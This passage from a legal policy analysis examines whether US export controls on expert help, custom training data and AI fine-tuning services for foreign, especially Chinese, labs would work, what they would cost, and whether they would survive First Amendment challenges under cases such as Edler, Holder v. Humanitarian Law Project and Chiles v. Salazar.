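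Neither existing rule does much about the Chinese lab, although many advocates of control worry about advice and data going to such labs. The ENFORCE Act would have applied to both kinds of help, but only if the lab's model was dangerous enough to be a covered system. An outside adviser might find that hard to judge before the training run has finished.

An answer on a public forum resembles a publication because anyone can read it, but it also solves one person's problem, as a consultant does. If the person asking is foreign and the code runs a weapon on the U.S. Munitions List, answering in public might not be a complete defense under the ITAR. The person answering usually can't tell whether either is true. A teacher at least knows who the students are, and general teaching is safe under the ITAR, regardless of any constitutional limit on regulating it.

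In the last case, it is unclear who furnishes the assistance. The company that runs the model is the only candidate, because the model isn't a legal person that can apply for a license or break a rule, and the customer can't furnish assistance to himself. The argument for treating the company as the helper is that it sells a service, its computers write code for the customer's particular problem, and an employee who wrote the same code for a foreign missile would need approval. But companies have long sold compilers and design software without anyone supposing that they assist with every product their customers make. A hosted model is somewhere between the employee and the compiler, and becomes more like the employee as it takes on longer tasks.

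This is already common in business. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed supplying advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. If the law treated the provider as the helper, the provider would have to learn what its customers' code was for, which Dagher acknowledges is hard for a company with millions of users. If it did not, the government could punish a consultant who spent a week writing a script, but not a provider whose model wrote the same script in a minute.

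### Whether the recipient would go without

Even a well-drafted rule would achieve little if foreign labs don't need American help. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart 2026) traces the careers of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. But the 80 with some American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China.

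American institutions evidently helped to train some of DeepSeek's best people, but a control on services can't undo that training, much of which was brief. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* reports that 63 percent of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. Career histories also don't show who advises DeepSeek today, so they can't settle how much a ban on advice would hurt the company.

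The strength of Chinese models suggests that controlling help with fine-tuning might not hurt their developers much. In April 2026, Lohn put these models about half a year behind the American leaders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, to roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models. These figures measure popularity, which depends partly on price. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that denial has failed, and that chip controls may have pushed China to build cheaper models of its own. The gap did narrow while the controls were in force, but it might have narrowed faster without them.

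The makers of a good Chinese model may have had American help. Lohn writes that all three leading American developers accuse Chinese labs of copying their models by training on the models' answers. Dagher quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which wrote that access to training environments from the American company Surge "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. He also cites one count that gives four American companies more than 75 percent of this market. An American researcher who visited the leading Chinese labs found "almost no data industry" there.

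Custom data is a better candidate for control than advice, because its sellers are few, large and mostly American. Dagher argues only that replacing them would use up scarce computing power and labor, not that China could never do it. This weakens the third premise to the more believable claim that the recipient would have to pay more or wait longer.

Advice is much easier to replace. A Canadian who leaves a California lab for Toronto and works with foreign technology could advise anyone Canadian law allows. Weinstein and Wolf also concede that the rules don't apply to activity that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreign person. That could include an American team writing a training guide that it later publishes. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) draws a similar lesson from encryption, which the United States once controlled as a munition. Those controls had largely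 collapsed by 2000 as knowledge spread through papers and open-source software. The paper predicts that AI experts will weaken new controls by moving to wherever the rewards are greatest.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of chip and remote-access controls would double the American lead in computing power over China in 2027, from six times to twelve. There doesn't seem to be a comparable estimate for controls on expert help, so nobody can say with much confidence what a license requirement would achieve.

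### What control would cost

The most immediate problem would be delay, since defense companies already complain about ITAR licensing times and fine-tuning plans change quickly. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which an agent found that its first attempt would take too long, cut its data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and started again, all within ten hours. If an agreement were broad enough to allow such changes, officials would know little about what they had approved.

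Open-source work would be harder to license, because contributors often don't know one another. Cremean argues that American AI depends on shared code libraries and on colleagues abroad who improve them. Under an ITAR-style rule, an American who fixed a foreign contributor's training script might be providing a controlled service, depending on the model involved. Cremean tests AI software against three factors that the Export Control Reform Act requires officials to weigh: how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect development at home, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean thinks most controls on AI software do badly on all three, except narrow controls on software whose military use clearly outweighs its civilian use, such as software that finds targets in satellite images.

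The Foundation for American Innovation replies that officials could tailor controls and use them only when necessary. That would limit the burden of the restrictions they impose, but it would do less to reduce the harm from uncertainty. Cremean writes that products under broad catch-all rules carry "the stink of current or future restrictions", and a customer might avoid an American consultant for the same reason.

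American labs would also have to consider their own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, and that the June 2026 order against Anthropic would have barred most labs' engineers from using their own best models. The figure overstates the problem, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But under a rule copied from the ITAR, helping a colleague on a work visa would be a controlled service if their project was on the list. A rule like section 744.6 would control that help only if the work served a forbidden use.

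Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop alternatives. One of his examples is commercial communications satellites, most of which the ITAR covered from 1999 to 2014. He thinks controlling too little is also dangerous, because widely sold technology eventually reaches China and Russia.

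Graylin and Rosenwasser see the same reaction to the Anthropic order. The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and a Japanese lab advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have built its model before the order, so the order can have changed only the timing and the sales pitch. But a consultant in London or Tokyo could use the same pitch just as effectively. The government could exempt allies from a control on AI help, as the ITAR does for some maintenance, but their experts could then sell the same advice to China unless their governments adopted a similar rule. Cremean notes that when the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies sold it to China in record quantities until their governments restricted it too.

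## Whether restricting expert help restricts speech

An expert who helps a foreign team by talking to it is speaking in the ordinary sense, and the First Amendment limits how the government can restrict speech. In their article for CSET, Weinstein and Wolf address this in two sentences, writing that controls on U.S. persons create no "prior restraint" issue because the controls apply to people's activities and not to "the information or software they release to the world".

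A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, often by requiring an official's permission, instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. When they allow a licensing system for speech, they generally insist on clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Export licensing has few of these safeguards. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual judicial review of agencies, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. Cremean expects courts to uphold export agencies' decisions in any case.

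Weinstein and Wolf's claim matters most when the help consists only of explaining public knowledge, as when a consultant explains published methods on a video call. She may need a license if her explanation counts as an activity, but if it counts as speech, the government would be licensing discussion of published material. If an American instead ships chips or runs a foreign lab's training job, the government can point to something besides speech. The ITAR raises the same problem for help with weapons. BIS's proposed exclusion for published items would have avoided much of this problem under the EAR.

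### Assistance as conduct

The best precedent for Weinstein and Wolf is *United States v. Edler Industries*, a 1978 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Edler, an American aerospace firm, agreed to give a French company data and technical help with tape wrapping, a manufacturing technique. The State Department refused to license the work, and the company did it anyway. The trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a suspended two-year term on condition that he spend ten weekends in custody.

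The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial court had read the law too broadly. To avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, the appeals court limited the law to technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the law applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court held that the law, read this way, controlled "the conduct of assisting foreign enterprises to obtain military equipment" and was not an unconstitutional prior restraint.

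The same court later applied *Edler* to information already available to the public. The defendant in *United States v. Posey* (1989) argued that anyone could have used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the data he sent abroad. The court rejected this argument as "essentially identical" to Edler's. *First amendment and ITARs* (1993), a mailing-list post, quotes the passage and calls it "somewhat confused". The ruling helps the government, but Posey exported data, and a document that the government will release on request is not quite as public as a textbook.

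Justice Department lawyers gave the fullest defense of *Edler* in *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). They compared an agreement to help a foreign arms maker with a conspiracy to rob a bank. A person who joins the conspiracy and supplies information that makes the robbery easier can't claim that the information is protected speech. The lawyers admitted that the two cases differ, because bank robbery is a crime and a French company that makes missiles breaks no American law. They thought the difference didn't matter, since the government has a compelling interest in suppressing such work and can restrict only the Americans involved.

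In a footnote, the lawyers suggested that the government might not need to show that the foreign company intended to make weapons. They reasoned that the danger comes from the technical capacity, and that the company could change its mind once it had that capacity. This argument would help justify controls on assistance with general-purpose models, whose developers may not know who will use them. But the lawyers called it only "a respectable argument", and it goes further than *Edler* did.

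### Training for terrorist groups

The Supreme Court considered a much closer analogue to a defense service in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids Americans from giving "material support" to groups the State Department has designated as foreign terrorist organizations. *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* quotes the definition, which lists training and "expert advice or assistance" alongside money, lodging and false documents. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human-rights group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes peacefully through international law.

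In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the government argued, much as Weinstein and Wolf do, that the law controlled conduct. The Court disagreed, since the plaintiffs wanted to provide only words, and whether they broke the law depended on what they taught. But it upheld the ban by six votes to three because national security was a compelling interest "of the highest order", in the words of Middle Tennessee State University's article on the case.

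That result depended heavily on the law's limits. The law applied to advice that people gave to a designated group, or in coordination with it, knowing what the group was. A person could still praise the PKK, write about it or explain international law to the general public. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the statute's ban on supplying personnel also exempts people who act "entirely independently" of the group.

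The Court also accepted the judgment of Congress and the executive branch that even peaceful training could free a terrorist group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. The government therefore didn't have to show that a particular lesson would lead to an attack.

The coordination argument applies easily to AI, since a consultant who spends a month with a lab's engineers diagnosing a failing training run is coordinating closely with the lab. The judgment about recipients is harder to apply. Officials could say that any improvement to a Chinese lab's general model may end up helping the Chinese army, which resembles the argument about freed resources. But most of the lab's customers may be shops and students, and nobody has found that the lab exists to commit violence. The Court also cautioned that it was not approving every future application of the material-support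 law. A ban on helping a lab that officials had found to be training military models would be easier to defend than a ban on helping every AI company in China.

*Humanitarian Law Project* doesn't settle the narrower question of prior restraint, because the plaintiffs challenged a criminal ban, not a licensing system. A license requirement may therefore face an objection that a flat ban would avoid, even though licensing lets some help go ahead.

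### Professional advice after *Chiles*

The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* made Weinstein and Wolf's distinction between activities and information harder to defend. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who used no drugs or physical techniques, challenged a Colorado law that forbids counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated her counseling as professional conduct that happened to involve speech. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one, and Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that her speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that".

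Gorsuch relied on *Humanitarian Law Project* for this, and arguably strengthened it. In 2010 the Court said the material-support law needed more demanding review than a regulation of conduct. Gorsuch described that review as strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He also repeated the holding of *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) that professional speech is not a separate category with less protection. An AI consultant therefore wouldn't lose protection merely because she gives expert advice for a living.

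*Chiles* also makes the bank-robbery comparison harder to defend. The government can still restrict speech that is integrally related to unlawful conduct, but Gorsuch stressed that Chiles's clients could lawfully take the steps she wanted to discuss with them. A foreign lab that fine-tunes a model generally breaks no American law either, so this difference from bank robbery, which the Justice Department's lawyers dismissed in 1981, now looks more serious. The government could answer that the Court upheld the ban on teaching the PKK to use international law to settle disputes, even though using it that way wasn't a crime. But the Court upheld that ban because the government's interest was strong enough, not because the teaching was conduct.

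Export controls, however, would not favor one viewpoint as Colorado's law did. Colorado let counselors affirm a client's identity but not help to change it, while an export rule would forbid a consultant to explain reward design to a listed lab whatever her opinion of the lab, China or AI. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that a law based on content but neutral on viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". She noted that the Court sometimes relaxes its review when a law creates no realistic danger of suppressing ideas. A rule about debugging training runs probably creates less of that danger than a rule about sexuality.

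Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that *Chiles* will affect more than bans on conversion therapy. The Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* objects that the Court overlooked the many ways governments regulate professional speech to protect clients. No court seems to have applied *Chiles* to an export control yet.

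The decision also protects only the part of an expert's work that is speech. An engineer who logs into a lab's machines, cleans its data and restarts a failed run is doing more than talking, and the government could probably require a license for that work without much constitutional difficulty. Code she writes is harder to classify. Even if a conversation is fully protected, a license requirement for advice on building a bioweapon would very likely survive strict scrutiny. Weinstein and Wolf are therefore right about most of what section 744.6 covers today. Their reasoning is weakest for the controls that AI policy writers want to add, which would apply to commercial advice with no known link to a weapon.

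### What the encryption rules allowed

Encryption is the closest precedent, because the government once controlled both the publication of encryption software and expert help with it. The litigation mostly concerned publication. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and discuss it at conferences. In December 1996 a federal district court held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was a prior restraint without adequate safeguards. Coverett (1996), a self-described non-lawyer writing on a mailing list, thought the judge would also have struck down the related controls on technical data if *Edler* had not bound her.

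A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. Both men wanted to publish to everyone rather than help a particular foreign company build a product, so their cases offer little protection to a consultant who does the latter.

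When the government moved most encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's at the end of 1996, it added a separate rule on technical assistance, section 744.9 of the EAR. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), the rule barred U.S. persons from providing technical assistance, including training, "with the intent to aid a foreign person" in developing or manufacturing abroad encryption products that would have been controlled if they were American. "Mere teaching or discussion" of cryptography, for example in a classroom or a standards group, did not by itself establish that intent, even if foreigners were present. The rule also exempted anyone already entitled to export the product itself to the person receiving the help.

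An AI rule that copied this design would let a professor teach fine-tuning to foreign students and an engineer argue about evaluation methods in a standards group with Chinese members. Once BIS had listed some models, a consultant would need permission to tune one of them for a lab in Shanghai. If the model's weights were public and she could lawfully send them to the lab, she could probably help with them without permission, unless officials treated the tuned version as a different model. The old rule covered development and manufacture but not use, so a copy of it wouldn't stop her from installing a finished model for a foreign army, though other rules might.

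The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) repealed section 744.9 on October 3, 2008, for reasons unrelated to free speech. BIS had found that people rarely applied for a license under it. They applied for licenses to export encryption technology instead, and mentioned the assistance in those applications. Since the EAR already treated assistance as a release of technology when it drew on controlled know-how, BIS considered the separate rule unnecessary. (It forgot to delete several references to the section, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification Rule* (2009) admits.)

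BIS said the repeal removed no license requirement for controlled technology. But an expert who uses only published knowledge releases no controlled technology, so the repeal seems to have deregulated the same kind of help that the ITAR still controls for weapons. BIS kept the protection for ordinary teaching in a note to its control list. It expressed no concern about losing control over help based on public knowledge, which suggests that this part of the rule had mattered little to it in practice.

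### Which help, and for whom

The Justice Department's lawyers drew a similar line between helping and teaching in 1981. They concluded that the State Department could require a license from someone who agrees to help a foreign arms maker. In general, it could not require one from a university lecturer, or from an engineer who discusses theory with foreign friends at home, merely because a listener might take the information abroad and use it in a weapon. They called this the difference "between conspiracy and assembly, incitement and informing". A public course on fine-tuning is on the protected side of that line, and an answer to a stranger on a code forum most likely is too. If the stranger then hires the person who answered, and the two spend a month fixing the code in private, their arrangement looks more like Edler's contract.

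However, the Court protected Chiles's counseling even though it was private and tailored to each client, so those two features are not enough to remove protection. The government also needs a good reason to stop the project that the advice serves.

IEEPA, the statute behind Dagher's proposal on custom training data, doesn't let the president regulate exports of "information or informational materials". According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog about the June 2026 order against Anthropic, such provisions codify First Amendment values of free access to information. In its sanctions rules, the Treasury has long read the exemption to cover existing works but not works made to order or business consulting. On that reading, Dagher's rule could cover data that a lab commissions, and his exemption for publicly available datasets would keep the rule from reaching the material that IEEPA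 protects most clearly.

Whether a control restricts protected speech depends as much on who receives the help as on what form it takes. The Justice Department's lawyers noted that foreign arms makers generally have no constitutional right to receive information from Americans. A foreign engineer who works at a lab in California is in a stronger position, because the First Amendment protects people in the United States whether or not they are citizens. A rule that required an American to get a license before explaining a training method to that engineer would restrict a conversation between two people with speech rights.

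The ITAR covers help for any foreign person, which the government can justify because the help involves a weapon. An equally broad rule on fine-tuning without a weapon involved would also cover help for a French hospital, and the government would struggle to show that the rule was narrowly tailored. It would have a better chance with a rule that covered only people who knowingly agreed to help labs that officials had publicly named for military work. Upholding even that rule would extend *Humanitarian Law Project* from terrorist groups to commercial companies, which the Supreme Court has not done.
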